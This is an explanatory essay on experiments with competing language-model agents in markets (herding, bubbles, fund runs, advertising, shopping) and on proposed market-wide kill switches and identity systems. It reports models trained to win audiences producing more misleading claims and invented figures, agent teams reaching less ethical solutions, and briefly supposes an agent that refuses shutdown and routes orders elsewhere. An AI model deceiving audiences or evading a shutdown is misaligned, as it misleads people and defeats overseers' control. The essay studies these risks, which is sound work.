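Dou and colleagues warn that giving trading programs less information or memory could backfire, even though the result with the missing last price seems to support it. Such a rule might stop the programs from punishing one another, but it could also worsen the learning bias that makes them too cautious. A regulator would first have to know which mechanism was at work, and the profits look similar in both cases. Hiding the last price from everyone would also deprive ordinary investors of the information they use to judge whether an offer is fair.

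## Experiments with competing language-model agents

Researchers have also tested competing language models on tasks other than pricing, including trading shares, deciding when to leave an investment fund, writing advertisements and shopping on customers' behalf. Each agent has its own instructions and mostly follows them, so some of these experiments come close to the case of the hundred obedient firms. They also raise the newer question of what happens when many firms run their agents on the same few models.

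### Do language models copy one another?

Herding means that many agents take the same action, either because they copy one another or because they respond alike to the same signal. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, looked for copying by repeating an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009. They used language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals from London.

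The experiment is a game for eight traders.

1. A computer decides at random whether an asset is worth 0 or 100, and keeps the answer secret.
2. Each trader says what it would do after a good private signal and after a bad one. It can buy, sell or do nothing.
3. The computer picks one trader and shows it a signal, which is right 70% of the time. It then carries out that trader's choice, and everyone sees the trade.
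4. The computer adjusts the price in response, and the next round begins.

A trader who would make the same trade after either signal is ignoring its own information. In one version of the game, a trader never gains by doing this, because the price already reflects the earlier trades. After two purchases, for example, the price is about 84. The asset is then worth about 93 on average to a trader with a good signal and about 70 to a trader with a bad one, so the trader should buy after a good signal and sell after a bad one.

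In another version the price moves slowly, because the computer is programmed to treat most trades as random. After two purchases the price is only about 58, but even for a trader with a bad signal the asset is worth about 69 on average, so that trader should follow the crowd and buy.

Hansen and Lee tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. One model played all eight traders in each session, and the table shows results averaged across the four models.

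| Share of decisions | Finance professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Fast price: followed the signal | 46% | 61% |
| Fast price: same trade after either signal | 19% | 9% |
| Slow price: followed the signal | 51% | 97% |
| Slow price: same trade after either signal | 12% | 0% |

Most of the remaining decisions were to do nothing after one signal or both.

The models may look more rational than the professionals simply because they often ignored the earlier trades. In almost two-thirds of decisions, they valued the asset from the signal alone in their written reasoning. An agent that reasons this way values the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. When the price moves slowly and stays near 50, the agent always follows its signal. When the price moves fast and reaches 84, the agent sells whatever its signal was. This fits the results, since the models traded against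 the crowd whenever they made the same trade after either signal.

In the slow version, copying the crowd would have paid in 37% of the models' decisions, but they never did it. Hansen and Lee then told the agent in its instructions whenever following the herd was optimal. With this change, the models copied in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency.

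The study describes these agents as guided towards maximum profit, but the note specified which action was profitable. The test therefore shows that most of the models will herd when asked to. It does not show that they would discover herding themselves if told only to make money. Nova Pro never copied, even with the note.

Still, an owner whose agent could earn four times as much by copying has a reason to write such an instruction. If every owner does, the later traders' signals no longer influence their trades. In the 9% of cases where the first two signals are both wrong, the copiers would keep buying a worthless asset or selling a valuable one, even though most of the traders probably had better information.

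### Bubbles

Copying is one explanation for bubbles, in which people pay far more for an asset than its future income is worth. In experiments by Henning and colleagues (2025), which Hansen and Lee discuss, language models traded an asset whose expected dividends they knew, and the price stayed near its true value. People do worse, and Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, cites one study in which even finance professionals produced bubbles and another that attributes bubbles largely to confusion about the asset's value. A language model that knows the expected dividend and the interest rate can calculate that value in one line of arithmetic.

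Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market with an order book and eight traders, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A share paid an average dividend of $1.40 per round, and cash earned 5% interest, so the share was worth $1.40 ÷ 0.05 = $28. Two traders had instructions to act as ordinary investors, two as optimists, two as market makers and two as speculators. The price started at half the share's true value in one test and at double in another, and the agents traded for 15 rounds.

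When the price started at $14, it rose towards $28. When it started at $56, it did not fully correct and stayed far too high, and many of the agents' own estimates of the share's value also stayed too high. So language models may avoid starting a bubble but fail to end one that already exists.

The design could explain part of this difference. Two of the eight traders had instructions to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic, and no trader could bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares. No people played the same game, so the test cannot show whether humans would have corrected the price faster.

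The agents' obedience may matter more than their arithmetic. They followed the strategies in their instructions even when this lost money, whereas a human trader might have abandoned them. A firm could change its agent's instructions at any time, but an optimistic instruction that looks harmless in one agent helps keep the price up if many agents have it.

### When to leave a fund

Some investments lose value because people leave them. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, simulated a fund with 50 investors. Twenty of them always stay, and an AI agent decides for each of the other 30 whether to leave now or wait. An agent that leaves gets 1. To pay it, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it must sell in a hurry. The payoff for each investor who stays is

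2 × *q* × (50 − 1.25 × *W*) ÷ (50 − *W*)

where *q* is the quality of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1, and *W* is the number of investors who leave.

If *q* is below 0.5, each agent does better by leaving whatever the others do. If it is above about 0.77, each does better by staying. Between those values, the right choice depends on everyone else's. With *q* at 0.55, for example, the formula gives these payoffs:

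| Investors who leave | Payoff for each who stays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 13 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.69 |

Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of agent in this game. One was the simple Q-learning program from the pricing experiments. Each program practised for 500,000 rounds. The other was DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers gave the same instructions to 30 separate copies.

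The Q-learning programs all left if *q* was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was higher. The language models agreed when the best choice was clear, but split when it depended on what the others did. Some predicted that everyone would stay, so they stayed too. Others left because they predicted a mass exit, assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or go, or planned for the worst case.

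The researchers then made the fund risky, so that it paid 2 with probability *q* and otherwise nothing, while keeping the average payoff the same. The language models behaved much as before, but the Q-learning programs kept leaving funds with a *q* as high as about 0.85, where they could have earned 1.70 on average by all staying. They left because a program rarely tries staying again after a few losses from it, a learning bias similar to the one that made Dou's trading programs too cautious.

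In a further test, each agent received a slightly different estimate of *q* instead of its exact value. This made the language models reason more alike. All 30 assumed that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some threshold, and followed the same rule themselves. With the true *q* at 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed.

The formula gives 0.97 each to the 14 who stayed and to the 20 investors who never had a choice. If all 30 agents had stayed, everyone would have received 1.10. Yet every agent was trying to earn as much as it could for its own investor, and none resisted an instruction.

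No single principal could have fixed this. If one of the 16 had stayed, the payoff for staying would have risen only to 0.98, still less than the 1 it could get by leaving. Three of them would have had to stay to raise it just above 1. Stopping all withdrawals would have given everyone 1.10, but the same rule would be harder to defend for a bad fund. With *q* at 0.4, the 30 agents' investors would each lose 0.20, getting 0.80 instead of 1, while the other 20 would each gain 0.30.

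The economic theory behind the game predicts that well-informed human investors would also panic and pull out of some healthy funds, so the danger is not specific to AI. The language models came close to that prediction. Replacing people with language models would therefore leave the existing problem in place, while replacing them with Q-learning programs could make it worse.

### Shared models and shared mistakes

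Agents can act alike without copying one another if they share a weakness. Suppose each of a hundred firms has an agent that misreads one news report in ten and sells by mistake. If the agents make their mistakes independently, about ten sell by mistake after each report, and the other ninety can buy what they sell. If all the agents run on one model and misread the same reports, usually none sells by mistake, but after one report in ten all hundred do. A firm testing its own agent would find the same error rate in both cases.

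Lopez-Lira warns that traders built on similar models could destabilise a market in this way, but did not measure it. The clearest evidence comes from a variation of Hansen and Lee's game in which red private signals meant good news and green ones meant bad news, the reverse of the usual convention. Although the instructions explained this, the Claude 3.5 agents got every decision wrong, selling after good news and buying after bad news. Claude 3.7 was unaffected, and Nova Pro mostly handled the change. If every firm in a market had used Claude 3.5, no one would have bought after good news or sold after bad news.

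That example is artificial, and the newer of the two Claude models did not make the mistake. But in a crisis, familiar signals often take on an unfamiliar meaning. Better models may make fewer shared errors, and those that remain could be harder to notice because they are rare.

The fund experiment is evidence against the stronger claim that agents with the same model will always do the same thing. Anand and colleagues gave agents the same model, identical instructions and the setting that minimises randomness, and the agents still disagreed. Tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to make their reasoning diverge when the problem had no single right answer.

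Even so, a shared model can bias a whole group in one direction. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and money from the instructions but kept the payoffs the same, fewer agents withdrew. They suspect that training had made the model cautious about financial risk, and that the financial wording triggered this caution. If so, every firm using that model would get slightly too many withdrawals, even if no two of its agents acted alike.

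None of the three studies can show how much a variety of models would help. Lopez-Lira used a single language model, as did Anand's team, and Hansen and Lee ran their four models in separate sessions. A direct test would keep the market the same and vary only how many different models the traders used.

### Competing for an audience

In the experiments so far, the agents stayed the same while the market changed. Competition can also change the agents if firms keep training them on whatever wins customers. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

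The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 people who read both and picked a favourite. El and Zou trained the first model to write more like the version that most of these simulated readers preferred. In a second training method, the model also learned to predict what the readers would say about each version.

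The instructions asked for honesty throughout. The sales agent had to stay true to the product description, the campaign agent to the biography and the social media agent to the facts. GPT-4o then checked about a thousand new messages per task for false or misleading content. For speeches and posts, the check for disinformation looked for numbers that were not in the source. These are the results of the second training method:

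| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Messages that failed the check, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, an article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, but the trained model wrote that it had killed 80. In another, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The share of campaign speeches containing populist language also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

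The paper's summary reports some of these changes in relative terms, so three extra deceptive pitches in a thousand appear as a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The evidence for that rise is also weak, because GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and twice found exactly the same failure rate for the trained and untrained Llama models. The evidence that invented numbers nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts is much stronger, since all three checks found it. But Llama became more accurate on the same task, so winning an audience does not always require making things up.

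El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by facts such as age, income and education. Misleading sales pitches and populism increased again, by an average of 18% and 19% in relative terms. Invented numbers in campaign speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour became slightly rarer. The harm therefore depends on what the audience rewards.

The experiment also had no control group of models trained on a random selection of their own messages. Such training might itself make a model less careful, so a control group would have shown how much of the change came from competition for approval.

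The gain in appeal seems to carry over to people. When human volunteers chose between product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama models, they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. Only 38 volunteers made these choices, across 49 products, so the result is less certain than it would be with 925 independent judgements.

A gain of that size is enough to start a race to train models. Suppose two shops split 100 customers equally and both use the untrained Llama model. If one shop trains its model, it gets about 56 customers and the other gets about 44. The second shop then has a reason to train its own model, after which they probably split the customers equally again. Neither shop has gained anything, and customers are worse off if training makes the pitches less honest.

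Instructing the model to be truthful did not prevent the problem in the experiment, but each shop can still control its model by checking the pitches, rejecting the false ones or going back to the old version. A shop that does this alone may lose customers. A rule for all sellers would remove that disadvantage, and American law already prohibits deceptive advertising. A model's maker can also impose restrictions. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign speeches, OpenAI's system rejected the job because it concerned elections, though it accepted the sales and social media jobs. Such a block applies to all of one company's customers, but not to people who train an open model on their own computers.

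### Shopping agents that take the first offer

Customers may soon have their own agents, which could protect them from misleading pitches or create new problems. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which language-model assistants shop for invented customers and other language models sell for invented businesses. An assistant might look for a Mexican restaurant that serves a particular dish and has free parking. It searches a catalogue, asks several restaurants about their menus and prices, receives offers and pays for one. In another version of the market, the businesses are building contractors.

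The best models came close to getting customers the greatest possible benefit when the search found the right businesses. Their results got much worse as the market grew. All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, so a fast reply gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as better quality did.

This bias would reward speed more than a stock exchange does, because an exchange ranks orders by price first and time of arrival second. If an assistant takes the first offer, a restaurant that charges $14 and replies in one second can beat one that charges $11 and replies in three. Businesses would then have a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food, although no customer asked for that.

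A single customer could avoid part of this problem by telling their assistant to wait for several offers before choosing, provided the assistant followed the instruction. In this respect the customer has more power than one of the hundred trading firms. But businesses would keep racing each other as long as most other assistants took the first offer.

The marketplace could remove the advantage of replying first, because every message passes through its central server. It could hold all offers for a few seconds and then deliver them together in random order, much as a batch auction does with orders. The assistants might still favour whichever offer they read first, but a business could no longer get that position by being quick. Some real marketplaces may have less reason to do this, for example if they sell the top position to advertisers.

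### Teams that work for one principal

Agents may also behave worse together when they are not competing. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared teams of language models with a single model on 12 tasks. The teams acted as a consultancy advising on business problems in some tasks and as a software team in others. According to Anthropic's research blog, the teams found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did, even though the models in the teams behave acceptably alone.

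Each team worked for one principal, who could in theory stop all of its agents at once, and no rival would have carried on in their place. But the principal would have difficulty noticing the problem, because the work looks better by the usual business measures.

The result also makes competition harder to study, because bad behavior in a market of agents may come from rivalry or simply from several agents sharing the work. To tell these causes apart, an experiment would need to compare agents that compete with agents that cooperate on the same task.

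How often teams go wrong depends heavily on the scenario. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, an essay about a similar experiment, describes early versions in which the agents behaved well. In one, a team could have played down a problem, but the evidence was so plain that the agents reported its seriousness correctly. In others, the instructions accidentally encouraged honesty, or a shared document let every agent see everything. The experimenter treated these as design flaws, since real organisations rarely share information so neatly. That is a fair reason to change a scenario, but revising one until the agents fail can show only that failure is possible, not how common it is.

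### What the simulations leave out

In the market experiments, no human watches the agents while they trade, changes their instructions partway through or switches them off. None of the experiments includes a circuit breaker either. They can therefore show what a group of agents does when left alone, but not whether the agents' principals would notice a problem in time or what they would do about it.

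The agents also have nothing at stake. Hansen and Lee set the exchange rate in their game so that winnings were worthless, then so that each unit was worth a million pounds, and the models traded much as before. Real firms go bankrupt, dismiss managers and replace software that loses money, which over time selects the agents that earn most. The version of the game in which the researchers told the agents when to copy may be a better guide to such a market than the version in which the agents ignored the crowd.

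Real customers can also find out that a seller has deceived them. A buyer who receives a watch case made of the wrong material can return it, leave a bad review and avoid the shop. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims in ways that their simulated readers could not. The penalty would be weaker for a campaign speech or a news post, because the audience may never check the claims.

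The studies also don't reproduce the speed of real trading. Language models need time to answer, so Lopez-Lira had to divide trading into rounds and put the agents' orders in random sequence within each one. That market did not reproduce the pace of the May 2010 crash. In a real market, language models would probably set the strategy while simpler, faster programs carried it out, but these studies did not test that combination.

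Unlike real markets, simulations let researchers rerun the same day with one agent missing. They could stop one trader, then five, then half of them, and see how many principals would have to intervene before the price recovered. Lopez-Lira designed his software partly for such comparisons and has made it freely available, but his published tests vary the starting price and the mix of traders, not which traders stop trading.

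## Proposals for market-wide limits on AI agents

Regulators are already discussing emergency stops for AI trading agents, although very few firms let such agents trade on their own. The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms answered the survey's detailed questions about agents. Firms could give more than one answer.

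| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% |
| Act within rules set in advance | 46% |
| Act alone, but ask a person to approve certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little supervision | 2% |

At most 9% of the firms expected to use agents for sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, within a year. Office assistants and coding agents were the most common kinds.

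These percentages are shares of firms, not of trades, and 2% of 105 is about two firms. One large trading firm could affect prices more than fifty small ones. But the large firms seem cautious too. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades. Lyudvig's *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (2026) reports on another survey, in which nearly half of the firms regularly used generative AI.

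Herding can happen even with a person in charge of each trade. For example, a hundred fund managers might ask the same model for advice and all approve its sensible-looking recommendation to sell. Many firms also know little about the systems they buy. According to 凤凰网, outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances.

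### What officials have proposed

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told central bankers in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (*Agents of change*). She doubted that people could realistically approve everything agents do. If an agent makes ten decisions a second and a person needs five seconds to check each one, the firm needs fifty people to supervise that agent.

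Breeden raised three questions for further study: whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough, whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop market-wide trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. The OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026) describes the Bank as researching kill switches, which makes the idea sound more settled than it was in the speech.

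Jonathan Hall is a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to Britain's financial system. In *Principals and Agents*, a speech on 11 November 2026, he warned that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). No single emergency stop would deal with all three. A trading halt can interrupt a sudden fall, but it does nothing about prices that collusion has kept too high for a year, and a badly designed halt can drive away the people who supply liquidity.

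In an earlier speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Hall proposed that firms test trading agents alongside other agents in simulated markets and constrain them with closely monitored risk and stop-loss limits. Testing agents together is clearly better than testing them one at a time. But stop-loss limits, which make an agent sell after a loss, could set off the same loop as portfolio insurance in 1987.

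The committee's own position is less specific. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the committee recognised that harm could arise even if each system worked as intended, and called for stronger safeguards as firms give their agents more authority. The measures in the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) include access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing of models, partly by specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute. These measures mostly apply to one firm's agents at a time.

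One measure does address risks shared across firms. From 18 March 2027, firms must report which outside suppliers they depend on most, so the authorities should be able to see when many firms rely on the same one. This would reveal a shared weakness before a crisis but would not prevent the crisis.

The FCA also relies heavily on individual responsibility. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said it would use existing rules to hold firms' bosses responsible for wrongdoing. This gives banks a strong reason to supervise their agents, but it is much less useful against the hundred firms' sell-off, because each boss could show that the firm's instructions were prudent and that its agent had followed them. *The Mills Review*, from the FCA, recognises that greater autonomy shifts the risk from harm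 within one firm towards harm to the whole system, though it does not conclude that regulators should rush to write new rules.

### Project Logos

Members of Parliament accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disagreed and pointed to its simulations, which would test for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

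The main simulation is Project Logos, which the Bank is building with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language-model agents manage investment portfolios in an artificial market. The researchers will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, under the same controlled conditions. They want to know how the language models interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. A BIS poster adds that later steps will study the agents under stress and try out interventions.

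A little mathematics shows why even a slight similarity matters. Suppose 100 agents each buy or sell $1 million of shares, with equal probability. If they decide independently, purchases and sales mostly cancel out, and the typical imbalance (the standard deviation) is $10 million. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions is ρ, the typical imbalance in millions of dollars is

√(100 + 100 × 99 × ρ)

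When ρ is 0.1, any two agents make the same choice 55% of the time instead of 50%. Someone comparing two firms would hardly notice the difference, but the typical imbalance rises to $33 million. At 75% agreement, the imbalance rises to $71 million.

BIS described the project as ongoing in June 2026 and had reported no findings. Its focus on portfolio managers suits the study of herding, since these managers decide what to own over days or months. It is less suited to studying crashes that unfold in seconds, where the order book and the speed of each program matter most. The planned work on interventions could still be very useful, because researchers could simulate the same bad trading day with and without a trading halt.

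### Where a kill switch could sit

Breeden did not say who would operate a market-wide switch. There are at least three possibilities.

| Who holds the switch | What could trigger it | How fast it could act | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each exchange | A price move or burst of orders, under a rule written in advance | Within a second | Other exchanges, unless they share the rule |
| A regulator | An official's judgement, based on reports from exchanges and firms | Minutes at best | Exchanges outside its legal reach |
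| The company that supplies the model | Signs of the same fault at many customers | Seconds, once somebody decides | Other models, and open ones that firms run themselves |

An exchange can reject an agent's orders without the agent's cooperation, so its switch would work even on an agent that refused to shut down. The agent could still send its orders elsewhere, as sellers did in 2010, and a capable agent might find an open market faster than a person would.

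A supplier's switch would reach its customers on every exchange, but it would be crude. Cutting off a popular model could stop a bank's fraud checks and customer service along with its trading. It could also leave a trade half finished. Suppose a firm's agent has bought $10 million of shares and is about to sell futures to protect the firm against a fall in their price. If the supplier stops the model then, the firm is left with unprotected shares and without the tool it would normally use to fix the problem.

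An exchange that wanted to stop only AI agents would first have to recognise their orders. The EU's MiFID II rules already require firms to mark orders that come from algorithms and to identify the algorithm, but the mark does not show whether a language model was involved, or which one. A model might write a trading strategy and leave an ordinary program to carry it out. If the exchange stopped only orders that a model placed directly, firms could easily avoid the restriction.

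A switch for AI agents would also not stop selling by traders that have nothing to do with AI. The Bank of England points to recent falls in South Korean shares, which funds that invest with borrowed money may have made worse. Suppose such a fund has $100 of its own money and aims to hold shares worth twice that. If its $200 of shares falls by 10%, it has $180 of shares and still owes $100, so its own money is down to $80. Its target is now $160 of shares, so it has to sell $20 worth.

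### Stopping only the AI agents

The usual objection to a kill switch is that it removes liquidity when people need it most. Whether it does depends on what the agents are doing at the time. In the following invented cases, there are 1,000 buy orders, 600 of them from AI agents, and 1,200 sell orders. Each order is for one share, and all the prices match.

| | Offers to buy | Orders to sell | Sellers without a buyer |
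|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone trades | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 |
| AI agents off, after placing 900 of the sell orders | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| AI agents off, after placing 300 of the sell orders | 400 | 900 | 500 |

The switch solves the problem in one case and makes it much worse in the other, even though the price falls the same way in both. An exchange with reliable labels on its orders could tell the cases apart, but only from orders it had already received. It could not see which agents were about to sell.

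Halting all trading avoids this problem because it treats buyers and sellers alike. The exchange can also use the pause to collect new offers for an auction, as the CME did in 2010, and nobody has to define an AI agent. For a sudden fall in price, existing circuit breakers may therefore be a better starting point than a new switch for AI. The new switch is easier to justify when one widely used model has a known fault, because reopening the market with that model still trading could restart the fall.

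### Who could misuse the switch

Anyone who can halt a market can also profit from it, since knowing about a halt one minute in advance would let them sell before everybody else. A government might be tempted to stop a justified but embarrassing fall, for example after it announced a bad budget. The system for halting the market would also be an obvious target for attackers, who could use it to close the market without breaking into any trading firm.

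This last danger is growing. Breeden said open AI models might be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and people could breach their safeguards. She also mentioned the security company CrowdStrike's faulty software update, which disrupted many organisations in 2024. A switch connected to every trading firm could fail in the same way, even without an attacker.

The authorities could limit some of these risks by publishing the threshold in advance, so that no official has to decide on the day, and by making each halt expire after 15 minutes unless a second body renews it. They could also let each exchange keep its own switch and follow a common rule, as American share exchanges do, so that an attacker would have to break into several systems. However, coordination would be slower. In March 2020, for example, futures kept trading for about a minute after shares had stopped.

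### Public goals in an agent's instructions

Breeden's idea of putting public policy goals into agents' objectives needs no switch. In its simplest form, the agent would choose the action with the highest score, where

score = profit − *w* × harm to others

and *w* is the weight it gives to that harm. Suppose an agent can earn an extra $1,000 by selling now instead of waiting, but the sale would lower the price and cost other investors $3,000. With *w* at zero, the agent sells. With *w* at 0.5, selling scores −$500, so the agent waits.

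This safeguard would act at every decision, as fast as the agent itself, and could prevent a price fall instead of interrupting one. But the agent has to estimate the harm, which is very difficult when a hundred other agents are selling too. The harm is also not always a reason to wait. If a company has just revealed that it is bankrupt, its shares ought to fall, and agents that held back would only let other people overpay for them.

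A voluntary scheme would also probably not last, because a firm that sets *w* at 0.5 gives up profits that its rivals can take. A regulator could require every firm to use the same weight, but would then have to inspect agents whose goals may be spread across a long prompt and billions of learned numbers. The rule would not change how agents behave in markets it does not cover.

A compulsory public goal also reduces each principal's control over their own agent, because the agent no longer acts only on the principal's instructions and the principal cannot remove the goal. This may be acceptable, since human brokers must also obey rules that their clients dislike. But somebody has to decide what the public wants from a market, and a mistake in that decision would affect every agent at once.

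### Agents that move savings

Some markets have no exchange that can halt them. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee also considered agents that move people's deposits and investments, which could leave less time to respond if a bank ran short of cash.

Suppose a bank has a million customers with £10,000 each and £2 billion ready to pay out. If a rumour leads 3% of them to move their savings each day, the bank pays out £300 million a day and has most of a week to find more money. If a quarter of the customers have agents that respond to the same rumour within an hour, those agents request £2.5 billion in that hour, which is more than the bank has ready.

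A halt on withdrawals would be harsh, because customers need their money for rent and food. Agents that expected a halt would also have a reason to withdraw money sooner. Deposit insurance works better against this kind of run, since a customer who will be repaid anyway has little reason to hurry. Insurance would not slow agents that move money to earn more interest.

Business Quarter reports that some financial firms have begun to restrict outside agents' access to customers' accounts. Each restriction protects only the firm that imposes it, and it also prevents customers from using agents that might find them a better deal.

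### Markets built for agents

Researchers have proposed designing whole markets around AI agents instead of adding limits later. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and co-authors describe a "sandbox economy", a market in which agents trade under rules of their own. They ask whether people design such an economy deliberately or let it emerge, and how easily its effects spread into the ordinary economy. Without deliberate design, they expect a large agent economy to emerge with few barriers between it and the ordinary one.

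A barrier might be a separate currency. If delivery agents bargained in tokens that nobody could exchange for money, a crash in the tokens' value would not affect anyone's savings. But agents can do little useful work behind a complete barrier, because they eventually have to book a real van or pay a real shop. Every such connection lets some problems spread beyond the barrier.

The paper also suggests auctions in which each user's agent starts with the same amount of virtual currency. This could help Ana and Ben, whose cars both kept choosing the motorway. Suppose each car starts with 10 tokens and bids for the motorway every morning, and the winner pays its bid to the loser. If Ana's car wins with a bid of 4, it has 6 tokens left and Ben's has 14, so Ben's car can outbid it the next day. A richer passenger cannot buy the motorway every morning, because the tokens are not for sale. The auction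 works only if the road operator keeps the losing car off the motorway.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), also by Tomašev and co-authors, starts from the possibility that very general abilities will first appear in a group of agents, none of which has them alone. Checking each agent separately could then miss the danger. The paper proposes several layers of protection, including market design, safety measures for each agent, monitoring and regulation. The market's rules would include circuit breakers that automatically pause activity when it passes a set limit.

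The operator of such a market could act within a second, because every transaction would pass through its computers. Deciding what to measure is harder than on a stock exchange, where every share has a public price. Agents that write software for one another or share information may produce no comparable number. The operator might count transactions or look for groups of agents that suddenly start working together, but a high count or sudden cooperation could also be a sign of a busy and useful market.

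Agents outside the market's barrier would not have to stop. Firms might prefer an unregulated alternative if it were cheaper, so the safer market would need to offer benefits such as trustworthy partners or legal protection.

### Identity and incident reports

Any limit on a class of agents requires a way to tell which agents belong to that class. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes systems that would link an agent to the person or company responsible for it, certify facts about its behaviour, and give it an identifier that others can check. The paper also discusses incident reporting and ways to reverse an agent's actions.

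An identifier would work a little like a number plate. Suppose a hotel's website receives 10,000 bookings in a minute. Without identifiers, it can either accept them all or block everyone, including real guests. With identifiers, it might find that 9,000 came from agents running on one model, pause those and contact the companies responsible. The website could make this decision itself within seconds. It could also refuse agents without identifiers, which would give their owners a reason to register them. The drawback is a loss of privacy, since companies or governments could use the same system to track what people's agents do for them.

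In finance, too, firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was allowed to do, according to Business Quarter. If identifiers also named the underlying model, an exchange could see how much of its trading depended on each model and could stop a faulty one without stopping the rest.

Reversing an agent's actions is slower and, like the cancellation of trades after the 2010 crash, could discourage buyers in the next panic. It may also be very hard once the agent has shipped goods or revealed a secret.

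Incident reports are slower still, because somebody has to notice a problem and report it to an authority that can compare it with others. The authority could then spot a small fault shared by ten firms before it causes a large one. But firms normally report only malfunctions, so if a hundred obedient agents caused a crash together, none of their owners would have anything to report. An authority would have to collect records from all the owners after any unusual event, including those whose agents had worked correctly.
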